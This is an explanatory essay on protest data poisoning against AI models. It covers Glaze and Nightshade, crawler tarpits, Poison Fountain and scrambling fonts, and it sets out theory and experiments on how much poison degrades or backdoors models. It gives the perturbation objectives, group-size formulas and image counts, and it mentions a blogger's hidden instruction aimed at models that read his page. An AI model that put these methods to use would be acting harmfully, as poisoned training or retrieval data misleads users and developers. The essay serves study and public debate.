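# Protest Data Poisoning: Will Tools Used by Data Owners Become a Lasting Threat to AI Reliability?

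## What protest poisoning is and what would make it a lasting threat

Protest data poisoning is the practice of altering or falsifying data so that artificial intelligence (AI) models that train on it without the owner's consent learn badly. Artists, writers and website owners do it to protest how AI companies collect their work, which distinguishes it from poisoning for crime or profit. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago released the best-known early tools, which alter images, in 2023 and 2024. Later tools, many by independent developers, serve false or meaningless text and code to the programs that gather web pages for AI training. Some people who use these tools want only to keep their own work out of a model, while others want to make the models worse.

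An altered picture or page does harm only if a model learns from it or reads it, so any estimate of the damage has to start with how the data reaches the model.

### How data reaches a model

Crawlers collect much of the data from the open web. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. AI companies run their own crawlers, and Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplies the raw pages for several open training sets. Outsiders can see only the public part of this crawling. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that people deploy against AI, points out that commercial operators don't publish what they fetch or store.

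Developers then run the raw pages through a curation pipeline, a series of filters that turns a crawl into a training set. A typical pipeline extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality (such as whether most words contain a letter or lines end in punctuation) and deletes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores pages for quality. These steps assess a document's form, and Zhang and colleagues found that none of the pipelines they rebuilt checked whether the content was correct.

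The data that survives goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning then trains the model a little further on a small, chosen set. People use fine-tuning to copy living artists. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes image generators that can mimic a particular artist's style after fine-tuning on samples of that artist's work. A data owner can have much more influence over fine-tuning than over pretraining. One illustrator's pictures are a tiny fraction of a pretraining set of billions of images, but the same illustrator may have made every picture in a mimic's fine-tuning set.

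Retrieval can spread false content without months of training, because many chatbots and AI search engines fetch web pages while they answer a question and build the answer from what they find. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who spent twenty minutes making a false web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Protesters use this route as well. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated results falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance, and that Vance had died of it too. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) blamed the error partly on the system combining its sources badly and partly on a Reddit group whose members invent stories for AI systems to pick up.

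The route also affects how long a falsehood lasts. One that came in by retrieval can disappear once someone corrects the page or the search engine drops it, but one that came in through training stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

### Blocking, opting out, cloaking, poisoning and trapping

Press coverage often runs together five things that owners do, and only some of them can damage a model.

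Blocking means refusing to serve a page to a crawler. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, offers this as a setting, and Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million of its customers had chosen it by July 2025. Blocking deprives a model of the page but adds nothing false to its training data.

An owner who opts out instead asks companies not to use the work. Websites usually do this through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, and artists can also add work they want excluded to registers. Neither method forces a company to comply. Ben Zhao, one of the Chicago researchers, calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent" in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, because an artist has no technical way to prove that a company trained on a given picture anyway. If a company does comply, the model again simply lacks the work.

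In cloaking, the owner adds a perturbation to the work, a small computed change that misleads a model but that people should barely notice. Glaze, the main example, does this to a painting so that a model fine-tuned on it fails to learn the painter's style. It is meant to give would-be copyists a poor imitation without noticeably affecting other uses of the same system, such as generating a picture of a dog.

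Poisoning targets what the model learns in general. Nightshade, from the same group, perturbs images so that a generator trained on enough of them connects a word with the wrong kind of picture. Anyone who later uses that word in a prompt gets a worse result, even if they have never heard of the artist.

Trapping targets the crawler. A crawler tarpit is software that answers a crawler with an endless supply of generated pages, each linking to more. Zhang and colleagues ran one such tool, Iocaine, on their own machine beside an ordinary static site with similar pages. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the tarpit it kept finding more than four new addresses per request, and 5,053 were still waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A tarpit uses up the crawler operator's time and bandwidth, but it harms the model only if the generated pages also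 get through curation. Cloudflare's version, discussed in Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), fills its maze with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. The pseudonymous developer of another tarpit, Nepenthes, was less cautious. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze to Trap AI Crawlers In* quotes the project's website on a "defensive" use, which hides a site's real pages among false ones, and an "offensive" use for people who "just want to see these AI models burn".

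Two fonts from 2026 fall between these categories. One, ShieldFont, made by a Brazilian studio and a Danish type foundry, shows human readers one sentence while the page's code contains another. According to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026), it swaps about a quarter of the words for others of the same grammatical type, so the decoy still reads as fluent English. The makers tested shielded passages on FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter used to build a large public training set. Of the passages that had passed the filter unshielded, about one in ten still passed when shielded. Running text-recognition software on a screenshot recovers the real words.

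Sans AI followed in December. Bledsoe (2026) reports in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans* that it is backed by RMIT University, the advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne and the Australian Writers' Guild. In *Sans AI*, the programmer Tom MacWright (2026) examined its output. One mode reverses the letters of each word and substitutes Cyrillic lookalikes. Another replaces the letters with arbitrary codes that only an embedded font can display, and adds a hidden notice refusing consent for AI use. MacWright considers Sans AI mostly marketing and a bad trade-off for blind readers, whose screen readers read the same scrambled text.

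Whether such a font works depends on what its user wants. If the filter discards the scrambled page, a writer who wants to stay out of training has succeeded, but someone who wants to harm the model has failed because the page never reaches it. One shielded passage in ten survives the filter, but it exposes the writer's content to training only if it still carries the real meaning. The font's makers found that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made their original factual claim.

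### From Glaze to Poison Fountain

The dates in this table up to Poison Fountain come from Zhang and colleagues, except the date for Cloudflare's maze, which is the month Schneier wrote about it.

| Date | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Glaze | Cloaks artworks against style copying |
| January 2024 | Nightshade | Poisons images that train image generators |
| January 2025 | Nepenthes, Iocaine | Trap crawlers in generated pages |
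| March 2025 | Cloudflare's maze | Traps crawlers in factual but irrelevant pages |
| December 2025 | Poison Fountain | Supplies poisoned text and code for websites to pass on to crawlers |
| July 2026 | ShieldFont | Shows crawlers different words from those readers see |
| December 2026 | Sans AI | Scrambles text for crawlers |

Individual owners have reasoned similarly. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, the web designer Eric Bailey describes learning that OpenAI had taken the blog's text without permission. Bailey dismissed robots.txt as a social contract that the companies had already broken, and thought blocking internet addresses would be an endless chase. The remaining option was something like Nightshade for text, and Bailey settled on a hidden instruction meant to waste the computing time of any model that read the page. Bailey hoped that if enough people did such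 things, companies would have to ask permission before taking content.

The Nightshade team had expressed the same hope in economic terms. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reproduces a statement in which they wrote that their goal was "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data expensive enough that licensing becomes a viable alternative.

Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, has a different purpose. On its website, the project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The member described the service as a weapon and said that regulation could no longer stop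 a technology already spread around the world. Futurism reported in January that the project had launched the week before, slightly later than the December date in the table.

A participating site forwards a crawler's request to a central feed, which generates a new document each time, in prose or code with deliberate errors. The project's developer can therefore change the poison on every site at once. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 new versions between February and June 2026, none of which required the sites to do anything. They also found that the developer had written more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum. Central control lets the developer update the poison quickly, but it also makes the effort depend on very few people.

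Poison Fountain goes beyond consent in its demands as well as its methods. A company that licensed every image it trained on would meet the Nightshade team's demand but would not satisfy people who object to machine intelligence itself. The site owners who pass on the feed may have milder aims than its operators. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, by the volunteer developer elmuerte, describes a web forum add-on that plants hidden links to the poison but, by default, also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to avoid them, so only crawlers that ignore the rule should collect it. The central feed gives crawlers no such instruction. When Zhang and colleagues requested its robots.txt file, they got more generated content.

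### Why motive matters to people and not to the model

The same technique also serves people with very different purposes. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who publishes many free web pages claiming that eating lettuce cures cancer, hoping a model will repeat it to patients. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who plants a secret loyalty in an advanced system to seize power. Marketers have an interest too. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which covers the Reddit protesters, an executive at the research company Kantar says Reddit has an above-average influence on what AI systems tell people about brands. States may also have an interest. A reader's comment under Schneier's 2025 post points to an Axios report on the Pravda network, a Russian operation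 said to have flooded search engines and crawlers with 3.6 million articles.

Training adjusts a model to predict the text it receives, regardless of why someone wrote it. An illustrator's deliberate falsehood therefore has the same effect as an advertiser's if the words are the same. Filters can't distinguish motives either, so the defences developers build against criminals and propagandists also weaken protest poisoning, whether or not the developers think the protesters have a point. Likewise, if a protester finds a way past those defences, anyone can use it.

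Motive affects both what people try to achieve and how long they continue. Protesters mostly aim for general degradation, which is worse performance for every user. Criminals usually have more use for a backdoor, a planted fault that appears only with a chosen trigger, so the model otherwise seems to work normally. Data owners who object to a lack of consent or payment can stop once they get it, while an advertiser has a reason to continue for as long as poisoning is profitable.

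Academics at Monash University argue in Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) that poisoning can amount to civil disobedience when it resists serious injustice. They also warn that people trust AI systems too much, so bad answers may hurt users before they hurt the company.

### What would count as a lasting threat

Reach, effect and persistence are the three tests that matter here, and a threat to reliability has to meet all of them.

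Poison has reach if it gets into training data or into the pages that a system reads while answering. Much of it will not, because owners cannot alter copies that crawlers took before the poisoning began, and developers can easily filter out images that are labelled as poisoned. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists against labelling them for this reason.

Effect means that ordinary users get worse results. Trapping a crawler in a tarpit overnight costs its operator money, but it doesn't change reliability if the resulting model is as good as it would have been. Making a model worse at imitating one painter doesn't count either, however much it matters to the painter.

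The hardest of the three tests is persistence, which requires the effect to continue after developers respond. The University of Chicago team writes on the Glaze website that the tool is not a permanent solution, since a future algorithm could always overcome today's protection. The team offers it as a way to protect artists until law and regulation catch up. Schneier expected crawlers and traps to keep adapting to each other and to use considerable energy doing so. DuckDuckGo's rabies story met the other two tests, because it reached a live product and misled, or at least bewildered, people who saw it. But one bad answer in June cannot show whether such stories would keep appearing after the companies involved changed how they choose sources.

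Three outcomes are possible. Poisoning may persist, with tools and defences both improving and some false material always getting through, enough to cause recurring errors without making the main models noticeably worse overall. It may escalate until people who use widely available models notice the difference, either because many more owners join in or because the poison becomes harder to detect. The campaigners in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* hope for this outcome. Or developers may neutralise it by filtering, by purification (processing an image to strip out its perturbation before training) or by relying on licensed data.

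People may keep poisoning data after it stops working. Artists could go on cloaking their pictures for decades while every serious developer removes the cloaks, much as publishers kept using digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks on digital works, after people had learned to break them. The outcome may also depend on how the poison reaches the AI system. Removing cloaks from images doesn't protect a search assistant that reads a fabricated Reddit thread an hour after it was posted.

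## Theory: how damage grows with the share of poison, and who moves last

Whether poisoning can do lasting harm depends partly on how fast a model's ordinary performance falls as the poison rate rises. It also depends on who adapts last, the protester who has already published a picture or the developer who can wait before training on it.

### How damage grows with the poison rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models from scratch on clean and on poisoned text and compared them. Their yardstick was perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as a person guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They defined damage as the relative rise:

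damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 21, the damage is 5%. Perplexity was measured on clean text held back from training, so the figure reflects general degradation, not the success of a backdoor.

The models followed the design of OLMo, an openly published language model, in five sizes from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The clean text came from C4, a public collection of web pages, and the planned training runs covered between 8.7 and 39.9 billion tokens. The poison consisted of conversations in which the user's message contained a fixed string of symbols and the assistant answered in random characters or, in a second set of runs, in French. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design, token budget and training schedule.

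The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

ε is the poison rate, C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a determines how fast the damage shrinks as ε falls. Neither C nor a was constant. Early in training, a was close to 1, but it then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models.

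Standard theory predicts that damage grows with the share of poison, ε, raised to an exponent of exactly 2. One can picture a model's error as the height of a landscape, with a fully trained model at the bottom of a valley. A small share of poison tilts the landscape and moves its lowest point by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom, height rises with the square of the distance, so moving ten times as far adds a hundred times as much error. The parameters shift by −εH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the valley and g is the slope that the poison adds. The damage is then ½ε²·gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the curvature of the error on the clean test text. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent is 2, and so cannot be fractional, whenever the error varies smoothly (analytically, in the mathematical sense) and clean training has reached a true minimum.

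Their explanation for the fractional exponents combines heavy-tailed data, where rare examples carry a large part of what there is to learn, with a cut-off, τ, that limits how much the model takes from any one of them. As τ rises, what the model misses in the rare clean examples shrinks in proportion to τ^−β, but the poison's influence grows in proportion to ετ^γ. The best τ depends on how much poison there is, and choosing it gives the exponent a = 2β/(β + γ), which need not be a whole number. If rare examples matter little, β is very large and the exponent returns to 2.

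They argue that the length of a language model's training acts as the cut-off, because the model learns some features quickly and others very slowly. They found signs of the necessary heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model. They offer the link to real training only as a plausible mechanism, since they have not tested several of its assumptions.

They also solved a simplified model exactly and found that its exponent, a, depends on how much clean data there is. With a tail of medium weight, a is 1 if the training data has plenty of clean examples of every feature. If it has only a few of each, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and a drops to 0.5.

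The exponent matters most when a protest is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% poison rate raises perplexity by 10%. The law then gives the following damage at lower rates.

| Poison rate | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.32% |

Even 0.001% of a ten-trillion-token training set is 100 million tokens, or several hundred novels. At a = 2 nobody would notice the damage from that much poison, and at a = 1 it would probably be lost among the ordinary differences between training runs. A few hundred determined people could have much influence over a model's general quality only if the exponent were well below 1.

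The exponent also affects how much a movement gains from recruiting. Doubling the amount of poison quadruples the damage if a is 2, but raises it by only about 40% if a is 0.5. A movement that is weak while small could therefore become effective by growing, whereas one that does noticeable harm early would gain less from each new member.

The larger models in the experiment had exponents above 1, so small protests would do disproportionately little damage if the trend continues. Halder and colleagues warn that the law they fitted could change at very low poison rates, because at some point the model has too few clean examples of some features to dilute the poison. In their simplified model, that usually makes damage shrink more slowly than the fitted law implies. Unlike most protest poison, every poisoned conversation in the experiment contained the same string, so the models may have learned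 to produce nonsense only after that string, which would have kept their other output cleaner.

None of this applies to backdoors. Halder and colleagues cite research suggesting that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, about 250 documents in one experiment, rather than a fixed share of the data.

### How large a coordinated group has to be

People who act together can aim at a particular result instead of spreading damage evenly. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many people this takes. In its model, each person contributes one data point to a company's training set, and a fraction α of people alter theirs according to a common plan. The company trains on the mixture αP* + (1 − α)P₀, where P₀ is the ordinary data and P* the altered data, so α is the poison rate.

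Members of the group plant a signal by adding a mark to their data, such as an unusual character in a text, and attaching a label the group has chosen. They want the company's classifier, a model that assigns labels, to later give that label to anything with the mark. Success, S(α), is the probability that it does.

The result depends on two quantities. The first, ξ, is the share of ordinary data that already looks marked. The other, Δ, is the largest margin by which ordinary data favours a different label over the group's choice for a marked item. If the classifier is the best possible one for the data it saw, the group can count on

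S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Real classifiers fall short of the best possible, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in August 2024. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the result, replacing Δ with ((1 − η)Δ + η)/(1 − 2η) for a classifier that is off by η.

Rearranging the simpler formula gives the size of group that is sure to reach a target success rate S*:

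α = Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ)

With the least favourable margin, Δ = 1, and a target of 90%, the group needs to supply just under 1% of the data if one ordinary item in a thousand already looks marked, and about 0.1% if one in ten thousand does. A small group can have a large effect with a rare mark because almost no ordinary data contradicts it.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, with a small language model that labelled each résumé with its owner's skills. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Changing only the text required about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or 1% to 5% of all the data, depending on the category. Even then, the group couldn't reliably control the model's top choice. Models that had trained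 for longer were easier to influence.

These small numbers don't apply to general degradation. Someone who wants to spoil answers to ordinary questions has to overturn associations that ordinary data supports throughout the training set. If every input counted as marked (ξ = 1), the formula would guarantee 90% success only for a group supplying about 91% of the data. The formula gives a lower bound on success, so a smaller group might do better than it guarantees. Still, it suggests why poisoning the meaning of one uncommon word, as Nightshade can, is more feasible than making a model worse at everything.

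A real group also knows less than the theory assumes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, note that members can't use several of the proposed strategies in practice and don't know the quantities in the formula. They show how a group can estimate these quantities by pooling its members' data. Because the estimates improve with the number of members, they conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to a group with the same share, though they tested this on artificial data.

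Coordination can matter more than a group's size. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé test with some members following the instructions wrongly, for example by inserting a different character. In some settings this cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group with 0.5%, in which 40% did. Most protest poisoners are poorly coordinated in this sense, because they use unrelated tools with different aims. Poison Fountain is an exception, because every participating site passes on material from one source.

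A collective also has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that taking part reduces each member's payoff by c, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A person who weighs only personal gain joins if the collective's success, S(α), is greater than c/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the collective must be ten times as successful to make joining worthwhile as it would if outsiders gained nothing. Cloaking gives artists a personal reason to take part, because it mainly protects those who use it. Pressure on AI companies to license work benefits every artist, including those who did nothing. Some protesters clearly act for other reasons, such as anger or principle, which the formula leaves out.

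### Why the developer can usually wait

How long any effect lasts depends partly on who has to commit first. This issue came up in facial recognition research before Glaze existed. University of Chicago researchers released Fawkes in July 2020, and another team released LowKey in January 2021. Both tools let people slightly alter their photographs before posting them. A system trained on the altered pictures was supposed to misidentify the person in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

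Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that tools for altering photos can't protect people from facial recognition in the long run. People have to alter a photo before posting it, and once a company has collected a copy, nobody can protect that copy again. The copy stays useful for years, since a system that learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30, so the company can wait for a better training method. The company can also get hold of the protective tool, because the tool has to be available to everyone, while users can't test their photos against the company's secret model.

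A company that finds a method resistant to past alterations can train on the old pictures alone and ignore newer ones until it can handle those too. An alteration therefore protects the pictures a company already has only if it defeats every future method. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there would be no arms race and that only legislation could protect people.

They tested the tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities, with one person at a time altering every picture they had "posted". A standard recognition model failed to identify protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

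After the researchers ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face, protected people were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector found 99.8% of altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

Model trainers could also defeat these tools by waiting for newer models. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model its makers had targeted. The April 2021 update fooled several older models but failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

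Upgrading the tool didn't restore lost protection. The new version of Fawkes could fool one model completely, but when a person had altered half their pictures with the old version and half with the new one, that model made errors only 6% of the time. Posting one unaltered picture could also undo much of the protection. The tests favoured the company in some ways, since the data was tidy and only one person resisted at a time, and they covered models from 2021. Researchers have since built tools that also remove the newer protections from art.

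The makers of protective tools can reply that they aim for delay and cost, in line with the stated aims of Glaze and Nightshade. Delay has some value for an artist who is losing commissions now, even if the protection fails in a year. It is worth much less to someone who wants to stay out of a face database for decades. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warned that such a person might even be worse off, having posted photographs they would otherwise have kept private. That warning applies less to artists, who mostly have to show their work to sell it.

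The argument from cost is weaker. A company can build one detector and run it on every picture, so most of the expense is the same whether a thousand people use a tool or a million do, while licensing costs rise with each work. To make licensing the cheaper choice, protesters would need many different tools that change often, or a tool that alters each person's pictures in a secret way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had built a tool of the second kind, and that a company could defeat one anyway by waiting for better models.

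The argument is strongest for facial recognition and weaker for language models. If a developer stopped collecting any new text in 2026 to wait for a better filter, its model would lack information about 2027, which would lower its quality. The developer could still rely on trusted sources in the meantime.

AI developers who wait for better tools also recover less from false text than from a cloaked painting, because the painting is still visible in the cloaked image. If a crawler has stored only ShieldFont's substitute words, no later model can reconstruct the author's sentence from them with any certainty, so a better filter can only discard the page.

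With retrieval, the protester can act after the developer has chosen a defence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observe that a person who changes their appearance in front of a finished recognition system has the advantage, because the system's developer has already committed to a defence. A protester who writes a false web page for an AI search engine is in a similar position. They can read the engine's answer, change the page and try again the same afternoon. The developer can respond by changing which sources the engine trusts, but can't rely on old pages to answer questions about today's news.

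### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas take the poison rate as given, but nobody outside the companies knows it for a commercial model. The relevant rate is the share left after curation, which could be far below the share on the open web. Filters may also discard crude nonsense and keep fluent falsehoods, so the poison that remains could be very different from the random characters used in the experiments.

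*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov et al., 2024) found that a group's success also depends heavily on the algorithm the company uses. The collective-action formula assumes a nearly ideal classifier, but a chatbot writes free text and is trained further after pretraining.

Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of reliability. It averages over every token in the test text, so one false medical claim would barely change it. A poisoned model could therefore score almost as well as one trained on clean data and still give a dangerous answer to a patient who asks about that subject.

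## Experiments on poisoning image models

If the collective-action formula is right, a small group does best by attacking something rare. The experiments behind Glaze and Nightshade support this for image generators, but they used models from 2022 and 2023, and image models have changed a lot since then.

Most of the generators in these experiments are latent diffusion models. A feature extractor compresses each training picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its shapes, colours and textures. Training adds random noise to the features and teaches the rest of the model to predict that noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps, following the user's prompt. Both tools rely on the fact that a change people hardly notice can greatly alter a picture's features.

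### How Glaze shifts a style

Glaze begins by choosing a target style clearly different from the artist's own. A style-transfer model then repaints the artwork in that style but keeps its subject and composition, so that a realistic portrait might become the same portrait in the manner of Van Gogh. The artist never posts this copy. Glaze uses it as a guide while searching for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to the copy's:

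minimise over δ: distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, δ the change, Φ the feature extractor, T the target style and Ω(x, T) the repainted copy. p limits the visible change, which Glaze measures with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look to people.

Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey, which alter face photographs, protected art poorly even when their changes were highly visible. Those tools shift every feature of a picture at once, including the objects in it and where they stand. Glaze's repainted copy solves this problem because it differs from the original mainly in style, so nearly all of the small change Glaze is allowed to make goes into style.

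A cloak that only partly shifts the style an image generator learns can still prevent a convincing imitation. The generator's output varies continuously, so a half-shifted style may put Van Gogh's thick strokes into a realistic portrait. A weakened cloak often leaves a face recogniser's answer unchanged, because the recogniser has to choose one name.

### How artists rated the protection

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by imitating 195 historical painters and four working artists who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. They fine-tuned two open models on each artist's work, with and without Glaze. One was Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the latest version of the best-known open generator, and the other was DALL·E-mega, a weaker model based on an early OpenAI design. For 13 of the artists, human raters compared four imitations with four originals and judged whether Glaze had worked. The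 main survey had 1,156 participants from the artist community.

| Model | Artists imitated | Rated protected without Glaze | Rated protected with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Working | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Working | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

More than 90% of ratings were still favourable when the artist and the imitator used different feature extractors, and when the researchers uploaded cloaked work to Scenario.gg, a commercial service whose methods they didn't know. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, 87.2% of ratings were favourable. The figure stayed above 85% when the researchers added noise to the pictures or compressed them and then repaired the output, partly because these steps also spoiled the imitation. Later methods of removing cloaks,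 such as LightShed, were more effective.

About 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures altered as much as those in the tests, and nearly a third would have accepted clearly visible changes.

These ratings measure what artists think of an imitation, and a client looking for a cheap book cover may be less particular. Some participants similarly said that, on close inspection, they could see differences between imitations of unprotected work and the originals, but they doubted that the public would.

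Some pictures may also get little protection even when the average result is good. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six other protection methods to 300 artworks and fine-tuned a model on each picture separately. They set a pass mark at roughly the point where half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When they applied one method at one strength to every artwork, between 10% and 18% failed, depending on how they measured success. Among the hardest quarter, between 22% and 49% failed. The average visible change was about three times the limit in Glaze's tests, on the same kind of score. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others, so an artist whose style is hard to protect can't simply switch tools.

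### Why a few images can corrupt a concept

Nightshade is meant to corrupt an image generator for everyone who uses it, even one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that the size of the training set matters less than the number of pictures that teach any one concept. They call the scarcity of such pictures concept sparsity.

LAION-Aesthetic is a public set of 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the nouns in its captions each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. Even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%. Treating each noun as a concept and also counting images captioned with closely related words, more than 92% of concepts still had under 0.2% of the images each. A poisoner who wants to change what the model draws for "dragon" therefore only has to outweigh the pictures of dragons and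 similar things.

The researchers first tried plain mislabelling, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A thousand of these usually worked, but the mismatch between text and picture made them easy to filter out. Nightshade starts instead from a real photograph of a dog with a truthful caption. It then generates a typical picture of a cat, called the anchor, and alters the dog photograph so that its features resemble the anchor's:

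minimise over δ: distance(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to |δ| < p

F is the feature extractor, x is the dog photograph and a is the anchor. The formula has the same form as Glaze's, except that the target is a different concept instead of a different style. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model receives features close to a cat's, paired with the word "dog". After training on enough of these pairs, the model generates a cat when a user asks for a dog.

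Nightshade needs fewer images than mislabelling because its images affect the model more consistently. Ordinary dog photographs vary in pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model differ slightly and partly cancel out. The poisoned ones all push the model towards the same standard cat. When the researchers used Glaze's method for this purpose, they needed about 800 images, roughly as many as with mislabelling.

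### What Nightshade did to four models

Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images. They also continued training three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new images each. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). For each concept, they generated 1,000 pictures and counted how many an automatic classifier assigned to some other concept. With clean models, the classifier did this for less than 8% of the pictures.

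The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. The pictures that still counted as correct were often broken, such as a dog with six legs. After 50 poisoned images, the 185 people in a user study considered only 20% of these pictures usable.

The damage spread to related words, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows how often SDXL generated the wrong image after an attack on a single concept.

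| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Unrelated | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The poisoned model generated unrelated concepts no worse than a clean model did. Adding 200 poisoned images of an art style also spoiled more than 91% of the pictures that users requested by naming one of its painters.

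Poison made with one of the four models also worked on the others, with success rates between 72% and 90% when 200 poisoned images were used. After the researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Filters that discarded unusual images or poorly matching captions lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points, and replacing every caption with a machine-written one lowered it by less than six.

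### How many images a real attack would need

The small numbers of poisoned images depend heavily on the experiment's design. SDXL had already learned each concept from a very large number of clean pictures, but the poisoned images competed mainly with the clean ones in the new batch. At the 0.1% frequency of "dog", a batch of 100,000 contains about 100 pictures with that word in the caption, so 100 poisoned ones would match them in number. A developer who adds small batches of freshly scraped images to an old model is therefore more vulnerable to poisoning than one who trains on everything at once.

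The researchers found that successfully poisoning a concept in the model trained from scratch required a number of poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to that concept. The following table applies that proportion to all of LAION-Aesthetic. This is only a rough extrapolation, since the model in the experiment was trained on a far smaller set.

| Concept | Share of related images | Related images in 600 million | Poisoned images at 2% |
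|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

A large, organised group of fantasy illustrators could perhaps produce 12,500 poisoned images of dragons, but all of them would have to reach the training set and link "dragon" to the same wrong concept. In the experiments, every poisoned image of a concept pointed to the same wrong one. Artists working separately may choose different words, and if their images pull "dragon" towards different concepts, much of the effect could cancel out, as it does among ordinary photographs.

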